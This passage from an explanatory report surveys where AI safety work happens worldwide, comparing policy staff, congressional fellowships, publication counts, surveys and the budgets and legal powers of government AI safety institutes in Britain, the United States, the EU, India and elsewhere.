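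The zero for India, Africa and Latin America is certainly too low for Africa, because the ILINA Program in Nairobi, a grantee in the SFF's 2026 round, is missing from both tables. The Singapore AI Safety Hub is also missing from both. When a search misses groups that an American funder has already found, its zeros are weak evidence about whether groups without foreign funding exist.

All of these numbers are also more than a year old. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are likely to finish technical safety fellowships in 2026, three to four times the number of technical researchers on McAleese's list. Most of those fellowships are short, and many graduates will not find a job in the field, at least not immediately. Still, with funding more than doubling in the same year, the current total is probably well above 1,100. It is harder to guess whether the country shares have changed.

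### Where policy staff work

Policy jobs are more closely tied to a place than research jobs. Influencing AI policy usually requires spending a good deal of time in Washington for the United States, or in Brussels for the European Union. Some government posts also require citizenship or a security clearance. The location of policy staff therefore partly indicates which governments can easily get advice about advanced AI.

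The table gives estimates for some of the main think tanks and campaign groups outside government. Except for Americans for Responsible Innovation, the staff numbers are McAleese's from September 2025. They cover only people working on AI safety, so an organisation's total staff may be much larger.

| Organisation | Main location | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | London | 40 |
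| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Washington | 34 employees in spring 2026 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Washington | 20 |
| The Future Society | United States and Brussels | 18 |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | Geneva | 10 |
| ControlAI | London | 10 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | London | 5 |
| RAND's AI work | Santa Monica and Washington | not on McAleese's list |
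| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Washington | not on McAleese's list |

CSET, part of Georgetown University, publishes research on technology and national security. The Simon Institute works on international governance, which is why it has an office near the UN in Geneva. ControlAI campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI systems. The Future Society has its legal seat in the United States and a team in Brussels. No single country seemed right for it, so its 18 FTEs are in the "remote or unclear" row above.

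London is almost certainly not a larger centre of AI policy work than Washington, although McAleese's non-technical list shows more staff there. About 110 of the list's 489 FTEs belong to bodies in London, including part of the British government's AI Security Institute and DeepMind's policy staff, while CSET is the only sizeable Washington think tank included. The list omits RAND, a large research organisation that has advised the US government since the 1940s, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works almost entirely on AI policy. Both omissions lower the American share, by an amount that cannot be determined without staff numbers.

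Americans for Responsible Innovation is also missing from the non-technical table. With 34 employees, it would be the largest American organisation there, and adding it would raise the US share of non-technical staff from 37 to 41 percent. A former member of Congress founded it, and its funders include Coefficient Giving. The *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* credit it with defeating an AI initiative by Senator Ted Cruz, and put its spending at probably more than $20m a year. That is almost $600,000 per employee, so much of the money must go on something other than salaries, presumably campaigning. A headcount will understate the resources of groups like this compared with a research institute that spends nearly everything on staff.

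The contractor who wrote the notes had searched for safety organisations for weeks, was still surprised to find one this large, and admitted to having mostly ignored policy. Other people who compile such lists may have overlooked it too. Technical researchers tend to know one another's groups from papers and fellowships, but a Washington advocacy organisation can grow large without any of them noticing.

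### Fellows inside the US government

Fellowships add policy staff whom a list of safety organisations can easily miss. Usually, a nonprofit recruits someone with technical knowledge, pays their salary, and places them in a government office at no charge to the office. The best-known example in AI policy is the Horizon Fellowship, which places specialists in AI, biotechnology and similar fields in federal agencies, congressional offices and Washington think tanks.

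The Horizon Institute for Public Service's fellowship has grown steadily. An earlier programme of the same kind at Open Philanthropy had 15 people in its first class. Horizon's 2025 cohort had 27, according to Longterm Wiki, and in a job advertisement from early 2026 Horizon reported more than 80 placements since 2022, with another 35 fellows on the way. If all 35 worked full time on AI, they would nearly equal GovAI's staff in number. However, some work on biotechnology, and those at think tanks may already be included in another organisation's headcount.

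Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a notice for students, lists the terms for the next cohort. Fellows train remotely and part time from January to March 2027, spend April and May finding a host with Horizon's help, and usually start in the summer. Junior fellows get $78,000 and can go only to think tanks. Ordinary fellows get $130,000 for a year, and a new senior grade, for people with about 12 years' experience or more, pays at least $190,000. All fellows also get $20,000 in stipends for benefits and professional development. At those rates, 35 ordinary fellows would cost about $5.3m a year, roughly a twelfth of the SFF's 2026 round.

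Over 90 percent of former Horizon fellows have moved on to full-time jobs in policy and government, including some at the State Department and the Department of War. The fellowship isn't responsible for all of these careers, since people who apply for a policy fellowship in Washington presumably already want to work in policy. But the number of current fellows still understates how many people the programme has helped bring into policy work.

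Fellows matter more because Congress has so few AI specialists of its own. *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* (Irwin, 2026) reported in October that no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, was about to become the first to do so, through a fellowship. In other offices, the staff member who handles AI also covers several other subjects. Congressional committees have their own staff, who may have AI expertise, but the lack of specialists in members' offices suggests that a few dozen fellows can add substantially to the House's expertise.

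Another programme, TechCongress, sends technologists to Congress but does not concentrate on AI. Its *Where They're Serving* describes a 2026 cohort of 15 people with backgrounds ranging from data science to climate resilience. Their work includes privacy and energy policy as well as AI. Only some of them belong in a count of AI safety staff, and it would be hard to tell which ones without asking each office.

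The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quoted a critic who saw a conflict of interest in the AI industry putting its people into Congress while Congress considers how to regulate AI. Horizon answered that the programme has no particular policy goals and doesn't screen applicants for ideology. At the time it had placed nine fellows with Republican offices and six with Democratic ones, and the host office, not Horizon, directs a fellow's work. That makes crude control of legislation unlikely. Concern about the programme's effect on legislators' attention is better founded, because whoever pays for the fellows decides which subjects Congress gets free help with. A legislator offered a free AI specialist may spend more time on AI than on another problem for which nobody offers one.

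Roughly 15 to 20 fellowships prepare people for AI governance and policy work, and several hundred people probably finish one each year. New ones keep appearing. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) added a Washington course in November for technical people moving into policy. Foreign organisations also run fellowships in Washington. GovAI, a London institute, ran one there from June to August in which each fellow completed a supervised research project (*DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up*, 2026). A table sorted by headquarters would count GovAI's supervisors as British wherever they worked, and would probably leave out the fellows.

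## What publication records and surveys of the field show

China and India are much more prominent in AI safety publication records than in grant lists or headcounts. The most detailed publication record comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's CSET. Its newest release covers English-language papers from 2019 to 2024, and ETO classifies about 56,000 of them as AI safety papers.

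| Country of author's institution | Papers | Share of all safety papers | Share of highly cited papers | Country's own papers that are highly cited | Growth, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 30% | 13.9% | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 16% | 13.5% | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 5% | 10.2% | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 6% | 12.7% | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 2% | 4.3% | 1,481% |

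The American and Chinese shares are both larger among highly cited papers, meaning the tenth of each year's papers with the most citations, than among all papers. An American paper is only slightly more likely than a Chinese one to be in that top tenth. Missing data probably explains part of the increase for both countries, because papers with no recorded affiliation aren't assigned to any country, and obscure papers seem more likely to lack an affiliation.

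India is the exception, with a share of highly cited papers half as large as its share of all papers. The ranking compares papers from the same year, so the recency of most Indian papers doesn't explain the gap. But citations depend partly on whose work researchers already read, so the low figure is better evidence of influence than of quality.

Based on ETO's growth rates, the ratio of Chinese to American papers was about 2.8 times as high in 2024 as in 2019, a change that six-year totals don't show.

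ETO's country table has no row for Europe, but the rows for Germany, Britain, France and Italy add up to 7,265 papers, or about 13 percent of the total. This sum counts a paper twice if it was written jointly by two of these countries. Smaller European countries would add a few percentage points.

Older ETO figures, which people still quote, differ considerably from the new ones. In ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, the United States had 30 percent of all safety papers, Europe 18 percent and China 12 percent. Among highly cited papers, the shares were 44, 17 and 18 percent. The apparent American decline since then is mostly due to a change of method. Thirty percent of the older release's 45,000 papers would be about 13,500 American papers, which is more than the number in the new release for a later period of the same length, even though American output was growing.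 According to ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, the team had corrected its affiliation data, which lowered some counts, and had dropped one large commercial source.

### How a paper comes to count as safety research

ETO deliberately defines safety research broadly, as work that tries to make AI systems do their job "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". This covers alignment with human intentions, the monitoring and control of AI systems, bias, explainability, and robustness (how well a system copes with unfamiliar or hostile inputs). A paper on whether a self-driving car still recognises a stop sign in snow would count. Most work on privacy-preserving machine learning does not count, and public policy research is less likely to.

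Nobody could apply this definition by hand to every AI paper, so ETO trained a classifier. ETO's *Documentation* for the underlying database describes the steps:

1. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and marked each as safety research or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of them and agreed with the first reading 75 percent of the time.
2. The team wrote 83 rough rules, mostly keyword matches, and used them to put provisional labels on those papers and 15,000 others.
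3. A statistical model learned from the provisional labels, and the team checked it against human judgments it had set aside.

In that check, 73 percent of the papers the model marked as safety research were safety research, and it found 80 percent of the safety papers in the test. At that rate, about 15,000 of the 56,000 papers aren't safety research even by ETO's own definition. The true number is probably higher, because some of the test papers came from safety-related conferences. Only about 2 percent of AI research as a whole is about safety, and when fewer of the papers being sorted are relevant, a larger share of those marked will be wrong. These errors wouldn't change the country shares if they fell evenly on every country, which is possible but far from guaranteed.

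ETO's Research Almanac, the tool that displays these figures, counts a paper once for each country where an author works, according to its *Documentation*. A paper by one author in Texas and one in Tokyo therefore counts as a full paper for both the United States and Japan. Only papers with an English title or abstract qualify. ETO has trouble getting Chinese-language publication data, so China's 12 percent is probably too low.

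Even so, China seems to publish less on safety than its share of AI research would suggest. *Still a drop in the bucket* found this within ETO's English-language data. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts China at 35.9 percent of all AI publications in 2025, the United States at 12.0 percent and India at about 10 percent. Those figures come from a different dataset and a single year, so they don't support an exact ratio of safety share to overall share, but the gaps between the two are large for China and India.

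### A conference count with China in front

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counted 1,521 responsible AI papers at six leading conferences in 2025. China had 812, the United States 394, Singapore 112 and Britain 103. The report identified papers using keywords under four headings: security and safety, fairness and bias, transparency, and privacy. Security and safety was the largest, with 641 papers, but the country totals combine all four.

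A year earlier, the United States had led China by 788 to 322. The American count fell by exactly half while the total grew by 19 percent. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publishing generally. That lead may explain the Chinese rise, but a real halving of American output in one year is hard to explain. A change in how the compilers matched papers to countries seems at least as likely as a real fall, and 2026 figures would help show which occurred. The United States still has the most papers over 2019 to 2025 as a whole.

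Broadening the definition doesn't always help China. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on AI bias, found the United States far ahead, with 337 papers with an American first author. When every author was counted, 389 papers had at least one American author, 79 had a British author and 60 had a Chinese author. China's strength in the broad counts therefore probably comes from technical subjects such as robustness and security.

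The broad counts also combine groups of researchers who have little to do with each other. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped links across the safety and ethics literatures and found that 83.1 percent stayed within one field. A few authors account for most of the links between the two fields. Someone who knows the safety field well may therefore never have met most of the people in ETO's count.

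### Why papers, grants and staff give different shares

| Measure | United States | United Kingdom | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund grants, 2026, by legal seat | 78% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Staff on McAleese's lists, 2025 | 51% | 27% | 4% | 0% |
| ETO, all safety papers, 2019–2024 | 21% | 4% | 12% | 4% |
| ETO, highly cited safety papers, 2019–2024 | 30% | 6% | 16% | 2% |
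| Stanford HAI, responsible AI papers, 2025 | 26% | 7% | 53% | under 2% |

Much of the difference comes from people who do relevant research but aren't part of the AI safety field as its funders know it. Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, has 93 papers in ETO's data, more than NVIDIA. Most of them presumably concern cars and industrial machines, and Bosch paid for the work. OpenAI and Anthropic have well-known safety teams but are not among ETO's ten most prolific companies. Laboratories like these publish much of their safety work on their own websites or not at all.

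The same thing happens at Chinese universities, on a larger scale. Tsinghua University in Beijing has 588 papers in the data and more highly cited papers (145) than any other organisation. Its researchers can study robustness without grants from California, and few of them would appear on a list of AI safety organisations. ETO's totals don't show how many of them work on catastrophic risk.

Britain has the opposite pattern, with 27 percent of the staff and 4 percent of the papers. Many of its staff work on policy, which ETO mostly leaves out, or test models for the government, which leads to fewer journal articles than university research.

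An author's affiliation also doesn't show where they come from. A Chinese doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon counts toward the American total, and would count toward China's after taking a job in Beijing. Publication data can show where institutions support this research, but they're a poor guide to how many Indians or Nigerians have the skills to do it.

### Surveys and training cohorts

The most useful survey for locating people in the field covers effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and from which many AI safety staff and donors come. The latest edition, Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024*, found that 34.4 percent of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5 percent in Britain, 32 percent elsewhere in Europe and 20 percent in the rest of the world. About 7 percent lived in low- and middle-income countries, and half of those respondents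 were in Brazil, India, China and the Philippines.

Of respondents living in Britain, 34.1 percent came from another country, compared with 12.4 percent in the United States. If AI safety researchers move in similar ways, counting them by where they work makes Britain look like a much bigger source of talent than it is.

The Netherlands had at least 100 respondents, or 5.8 percent of the sample, which implies a total of at least 1,700. Respondents choose whether to take part, and leaders of local groups encourage their members to do so. In a small country, this can bring in nearly every member. In many countries, 40 to 80 percent of respondents belonged to a local group, compared with 21.9 percent in the United States. Some countries have ranked in the top ten for respondents per head in one survey and had no respondents in the next. The survey isn't limited to AI, and many respondents care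 mainly about global poverty or other causes.

A survey that spreads through an existing network reflects both the number of people in the field and the reach of the network. Suppose that Britain and Nigeria each had 200 people interested in AI safety, and that the survey reached 60 percent of them in Britain and 5 percent in Nigeria. It would record 120 people in Britain and 10 in Nigeria, and the responses would not reveal that the true numbers were equal. The survey can still establish a minimum for each country, and it can compare people within the network, for example by how long they have been involved.

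Training cohorts have a similar problem, and some programmes also require travel. MATS brings its fellows to Berkeley or London for 12 weeks, with about 120 in each recent cohort. Its location therefore reflects where mentors and offices are. Fellows may come from anywhere, but they have to hear about the programme, win a place and, often, get a visa. BlueDot Impact teaches online, so participants can stay at home, and their home countries would be better evidence of where people are interested.

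Surveys of former MATS fellows have mostly been about careers. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied (46 percent of those alumni), 78 percent were working on alignment or control. A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that these respondents chose to take part and were disproportionately engaged or successful. Fellows who went home and found no safety job are probably the least likely to answer, which matters if such jobs are scarce in their countries.

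### Who wrote and advised on the International AI Safety Report

Governments agreed at a British summit in 2023 to commission a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI. The latest edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), lists its contributors and their institutions, so readers can compare the people who wrote it with those who only commented.

Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal, chaired it. Of the 33 writers under him, 11 were at American institutions and 11 at British ones. Five worked elsewhere in Europe, two in Canada and one at a Chinese organisation, Concordia AI. Three were independent or hard to assign to a country. None gave an affiliation in India, Africa or Latin America.

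The 24 senior advisers, who reviewed drafts, were a little more varied. Nine had American affiliations, four British, two Chinese and two Latin American, at universities in Brazil and Chile. (One of the nine is Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament who is listed under Stanford.)

The expert advisory panel was drawn far more widely, with members from at least 29 countries, including China, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile and Mexico, as well as from the EU, the OECD and the UN. But governments and international bodies nominated them, mostly based on who had been invited to the 2023 summit. A seat therefore shows that a government took part, but is weak evidence of how many safety researchers the country has. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers controlled the text.

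Panel membership only loosely follows a country's capacity. The panel list that the British government published for the *International AI Safety Report* in July 2025 included a lawyer from the US Commerce Department. By February 2026, the United States was no longer among the countries listed, although Americans still made up a third of the writers.

How such bodies recruit makes a large difference to where their members come from. For its own scientific panel on AI, the United Nations held an open call that drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. It chose 40 people, partly for geographical balance. According to the research institute IISD, the panel has members from at least eight African countries, including Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Uganda, and two members each from the United States and China. The panel covers the opportunities and impacts of AI as well as its risks,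 so most applicants may never have worked on AI safety in the narrow sense. Still, people with relevant expertise applied from many countries where the effective altruism survey has few respondents or none.

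## Government institutes: budgets, staff and powers

Britain's AI safety institute has about eight times the annual budget of its American counterpart, even though the United States has most of the frontier developers and philanthropic money. The European Union's AI Office has the strongest legal powers, and has been able to enforce rules on general-purpose AI models since August 2026.

The table lists official bodies outside China, which has state-backed bodies of its own. A blank cell means there is no official figure to rely on. Amounts are in local currency and cover different periods, so they can't be ranked directly.

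| Body | Staff | Public money | Main task | Legal powers over AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | over 100 technical staff | about £60m a year; another £120m announced in October 2026 | Tests frontier models, studies safeguards, funds research | None; developers cooperate voluntarily |
| US: Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | | up to $10m appropriated for fiscal 2026 | Tests models and develops voluntary standards | None of its own |
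| EU: AI Office | over 125 in 2025 | | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Can demand information, test models and order changes or withdrawal; the Commission can fine |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | | | Writes guidance on safety testing | None |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | | | Research and testing | None; a ministry enforces the AI law |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | | S$50m announced in 2022 for the centre that hosts it | Research on testing methods | None |
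| Canada: AI Safety Institute | | C$50m over five years, announced in 2024 | Carries out and funds research | None |
| France: INESIA | | | Coordinates existing public bodies | None |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | | A$29.9m announced in 2025 | Tests models and advises government | None |
| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | | ₹20.46 crore for the wider programme it belongs to | Coordinates research at universities and other partners | None |
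| Kenya: government delegates to the international network | | | Takes part in joint work | None |

Only two rows have a staff number, and they aren't comparable because the British figure counts only technical staff, while the European one counts everyone in an office that also promotes the use of AI.

McAleese's 2025 list included 51 technical staff in the British government. Replacing that with the official figure of 100 raises Britain's share of the world's listed AI safety staff from 27 to 30 percent. The list also missed most of the government capacity in Asia, because it included nobody at the institutes of Japan, South Korea or Singapore.

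### Money announced, appropriated and spent

Governments usually announce money first, then a legislature appropriates it (gives legal permission to spend it), and an agency spends it later. Most of the sums in the table are announced amounts. The American figure is an appropriation, and none of the sums is actual spending.

The gap between appropriation and spending can be large. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, Congress appropriated $51.0m for all of the agency's AI work in 2025, but NIST committed $38.2m of it to salaries, contracts and other costs. For 2026 NIST expected to commit $70.0m, which is $14m more than that year's appropriation and presumably includes the money left over from 2025. Appropriations rose 10 percent between the two years,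 while commitments were expected to rise 83 percent.

American budgets have one more stage, authorisation, in which Congress passes a law allowing a programme to receive up to a certain amount. The programme gets no money until Congress passes a separate appropriation, which is often smaller. Newspaper reports of "funding" for CAISI may refer to any of these stages.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

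The AI Security Institute is a directorate of Britain's science department. It has over 100 technical staff, including former senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has priority access to leading models. It tests models, works on safeguards, alignment and control, and advises policymakers on its findings.

A recent study by the institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. A government that relied on developers' own tests would find it hard to get this kind of comparison, because developers don't have their competitors' unreleased models and have little reason to publish unflattering results.

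The estimate of £60m a year is based on an Associated Press comparison, which put CAISI's $10m at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. That implies about $80m, or £60m at the October 2026 exchange rate. The British institute quoted £66m a year when recruiting in 2025, so the estimate looks about right.

In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute "an additional £120 million" for testing, research and technical standards, but gave no period for spending it. Over three years, the money would add £40m a year, or two-thirds of the current budget. Over five, it would add £24m a year. The announcement came a few days before the annual Budget, so Parliament had not yet approved the money.

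The £120m was one of four security items in the announcement, which come to £415m:

- £165m for biosecurity, including £100m for a new AI Biosecurity Lab
- £120m for the AI Security Institute
- £70m for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical computer systems
- £60m for a "National Cyber Shield" that will use AI agents in defence

Under the narrow definition, the £120m is the only item in the £415m that clearly counts as AI safety funding, though some of the rest would reduce the damage from misuse. The biosecurity lab will use AI to detect biological threats, which would help as much in a natural outbreak as in one caused by a pathogen someone designed with a model. The cyber items are mostly for defending computers against attackers of any kind.

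OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the biosecurity lab up to £200m in credits for using their models. That is up to twice the government's cash funding for the lab, although credits cost a company less to provide than their list price.

#### The Alignment Project

The institute's pooled research fund, the Alignment Project, began in July 2025 with £15m and had grown to £27m by the time it made its first 60 awards, which averaged at most £450,000 each. Researchers outside Britain can apply, and some awards include computing power as well as cash.

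OpenAI announced a contribution of £5.6m to the £27m fund, about a fifth of the total, and Canada's AI safety institute is another backer. Adding the whole fund to the British institute's annual budget would therefore overstate British public spending.

Still, the fund lets the institute influence more research than its own budget would pay for. British officials run the competition and decide what research to look for, while an American company or a Canadian agency pays part of the cost. Few other institutes in the table seem able to attract outside money this way.

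The institute has no legal power to inspect a model, so its access depends on companies that also contribute to its research fund. A company unhappy with a harsh report could withdraw both its access and its contributions. No public evidence shows that the institute has softened a finding for this reason, but outsiders would find it difficult to tell. A law requiring developers to give access would remove most of the problem, but Britain has not passed one.

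### The American centre

The American body began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), with "Super Intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. The 2027 budget documents still use the name CAISI.

Its funding is small by any measure. The agreement behind the 2026 appropriation, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gives NIST "no less than" $55m for AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10m is for CAISI. The larger number is a minimum and the smaller one is a maximum, so NIST could legally give the centre less. Several amounts have been under discussion for 2027 and later:

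| Source of the figure | Amount for CAISI | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | up to $10m | Money that Congress has approved |
| NIST's budget documents | $11m | Stated starting point for 2027 |
| President's 2027 request | $27m or $28m | A proposal to Congress |
| House science committee's bill | $20m a year, 2027–2032 | A proposed authorisation |
| Amendment by Representative Jay Obernolte | $100m a year | Withdrawn |

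NIST's starting point is $1m higher than the maximum that Congress set, and the documents give no reason. The request is $27m in the budget submission, but *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, puts it at $28m. Rounding may account for some of these differences. For most purposes $1m is trivial, but it is a tenth of the centre's current budget.

The extra $16m for CAISI was the only programme increase in the administration's 2027 request for NIST, which would have cut the agency's budget from $1.85bn to $854m. Much of that cut came from ending one-off projects that members of Congress had added. Of the $16m, $11m was for rapid testing of American and foreign models and $5m for research and published evaluations.

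The request would also pay for 34 new positions, including AI scientists, evaluators and two specialists in offensive hacking. NIST expected to fill about three-quarters of that capacity in the first year, so it budgeted for 25 full-time equivalents. The highest listed salary was $169,279, which is less than the senior grade of the Horizon Fellowship pays and far less than AI companies can pay.

The centre's current staff size is hard to determine. NIST's AI work as a whole had 82 full-time equivalents in the 2026 budget. If CAISI's share of the staff matched its share of the money, it would have about 16. This is a crude guess, since the centre may pay more per person or borrow people from elsewhere, but it suggests McAleese's figure of 10 for the US government was at least the right order of magnitude.

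Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that the House science committee had voted unanimously to make the centre permanent in law. Obernolte, who wrote the bill, called its $20m a year "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100m, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman also wanted a higher figure.

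The Senate published its draft spending bills, including the one that covers NIST, on November 12, according to McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the fields that its recommendation for NIST and two other science agencies would support. The House must agree to any funding the Senate proposes for CAISI before the centre can spend it. A stopgap law keeps the government running until December 11, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

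#### Leadership and independence

The centre also has problems that more money would not solve. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, described it as having no permanent leader. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has since also served as the centre's acting director.

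The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. But its budget request committed it to publishing eight evaluations in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. The halt seems fairly recent, since NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out only in June. For a while, the American and British institutes were both publishing on that model.

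Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, in which case the centre would be useful to the government but, without the freedom to publish, could not help anyone trying to check the government's decisions.

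The centre's mission has also moved away from AI safety in the narrow sense. In March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. None explicitly mentions loss of control. Misuse remains part of the work, since the budget request mentions cyber, chemical and biological threats, but counting the whole $10m as safety spending would probably overstate the amount.

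Other parts of the US government besides CAISI also test models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group that includes experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Security Agency. Some of these agencies know classified facts about weapons that no AI company knows. Their AI testing has no public budget line, so total US capacity is larger than CAISI's by an unknown amount.

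### American donors and the American state

American funders dominate AI safety philanthropy, but the US government institute has no similar lead over other countries' institutes. The table below compares each country's institute with the money that AI safety funders based there are expected to provide in 2026.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety funders, expected 2026 giving | about $1.4bn | about $300m |
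| Public institute, annual budget | $10m | about $80m |
| Institute's budget as a share of funders' giving | 0.7% | 27% |

The classified work might narrow this gap, but the other proposals for CAISI mostly wouldn't. The $27m the president requested would give the centre a third of the British institute's current budget, not counting any of the extra £120m. Only Obernolte's withdrawn amendment would have put it ahead.

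Some individual private grants are now larger than CAISI's annual budget. Coefficient Giving's 2026 grant to Redwood Research is worth about $35m a year, more than three times CAISI's budget. Its grant to Resolution is worth up to $160m, twice the annual budget of the British institute. Resolution's leader used to work at that institute.

American nonprofits do some of the work that a government institute would otherwise do. METR tests models for dangerous abilities, and policy fellowships supply Congress with specialists. Private money can replace much of a public institute's research, but little of its authority. A nonprofit usually can't see classified intelligence on biological weapons, and it can't speak for the government when a company disputes its findings.

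### The EU AI Office and its enforcement powers

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Unlike the British and American institutes, it can act against a developer that doesn't want to cooperate. Its powers come from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and apply to companies that sell or release general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based.

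The law came into force in stages. Since August 2, 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had duties such as documenting how they trained a model. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The part of the law closest to AI safety in the narrow sense is its stricter rules for models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a level that leading models passed some time ago. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

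If the office suspects a problem, it can proceed roughly as follows:

1. It asks the provider for documents and other information.
2. If those aren't enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. It can require the provider to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
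4. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules, gives misleading information or refuses access.

The maximum fine is:

maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600m. For a company with a turnover of €200m, 3 percent would be €6m, so the €15m limit applies. These are maximums, and the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

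Four months is too short to judge how the office will use these powers. It can demand a model's source code, but it also needs people who can understand the code, and only some of its staff work on frontier models. McAleese counted 50 of the office's staff as AI safety staff in 2025, fewer than half of the official total. The office can partly make up for this by hiring outside evaluators, and companies have good reason to answer even a small team's questions because they can be fined for refusing access.

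Britain's institute has more experience of testing frontier models, but it relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. The EU's AI Office is newer to the technical work but can require access, an advantage that staff and budget figures don't show.

### The smaller institutes

South Korea is the other country in the table with a broad AI law, which took effect in January 2026. The law gives the safety institute a statutory basis, but the science ministry enforces it. The maximum fine is ₩30 million (around $20,000), which would be negligible for a large developer, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

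Several other institutes are new functions of older organisations. Singapore gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which had received its S$50m two years earlier for a broader programme on trustworthy technology. Japan's institute is inside a government agency for information technology. France's INESIA is not a separate legal entity and coordinates the work of bodies such as the national cybersecurity agency and the research institute Inria. It is hard to tell how much of the hosts' money and staff is devoted to AI safety, which is one reason these institutes' rows have so many gaps.

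Canada planned to spend C$50m on its institute over five years, an average of C$10m a year, or about US$7m. That is nearly as much as the United States appropriated for CAISI, although Canada's economy is less than a tenth of the size. Australia announced its institute only in November 2025, with A$29.9m. If that covers four years, it comes to about US$5m a year.

### India's 0.2 percent

India's safety funding is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024 with ₹10,372 crore over five years. A crore is ten million, so this is about ₹104 billion, or more than $1 billion. One part of the mission, called "Safe and Trusted AI", has ₹20.46 crore:

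₹20.46 crore ÷ ₹10,372 crore = 0.00197, or about 0.2 percent

The mission set aside ₹4,563 crore for computing power, 223 times as much as for safe and trusted AI, which has the smallest budget of the mission's seven main parts. The next smallest, a platform for datasets, has almost ten times as much.

The 0.2 percent figure is low partly because of the choice of denominator. Computing hardware is so expensive that any safety programme would look small beside it. Similarly, CAISI's $10m is 18 percent of NIST's AI money but 0.5 percent of NIST's whole appropriation, and few people would judge American priorities from the second number alone.

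The absolute amount is a better basis for comparison. ₹20.46 crore over five years is about ₹4 crore a year, or somewhat less than $500,000. That is perhaps a twentieth of CAISI's small budget and well under 1 percent of Britain's. Salaries are lower in India, so the money will pay for more researchers than it would in London, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

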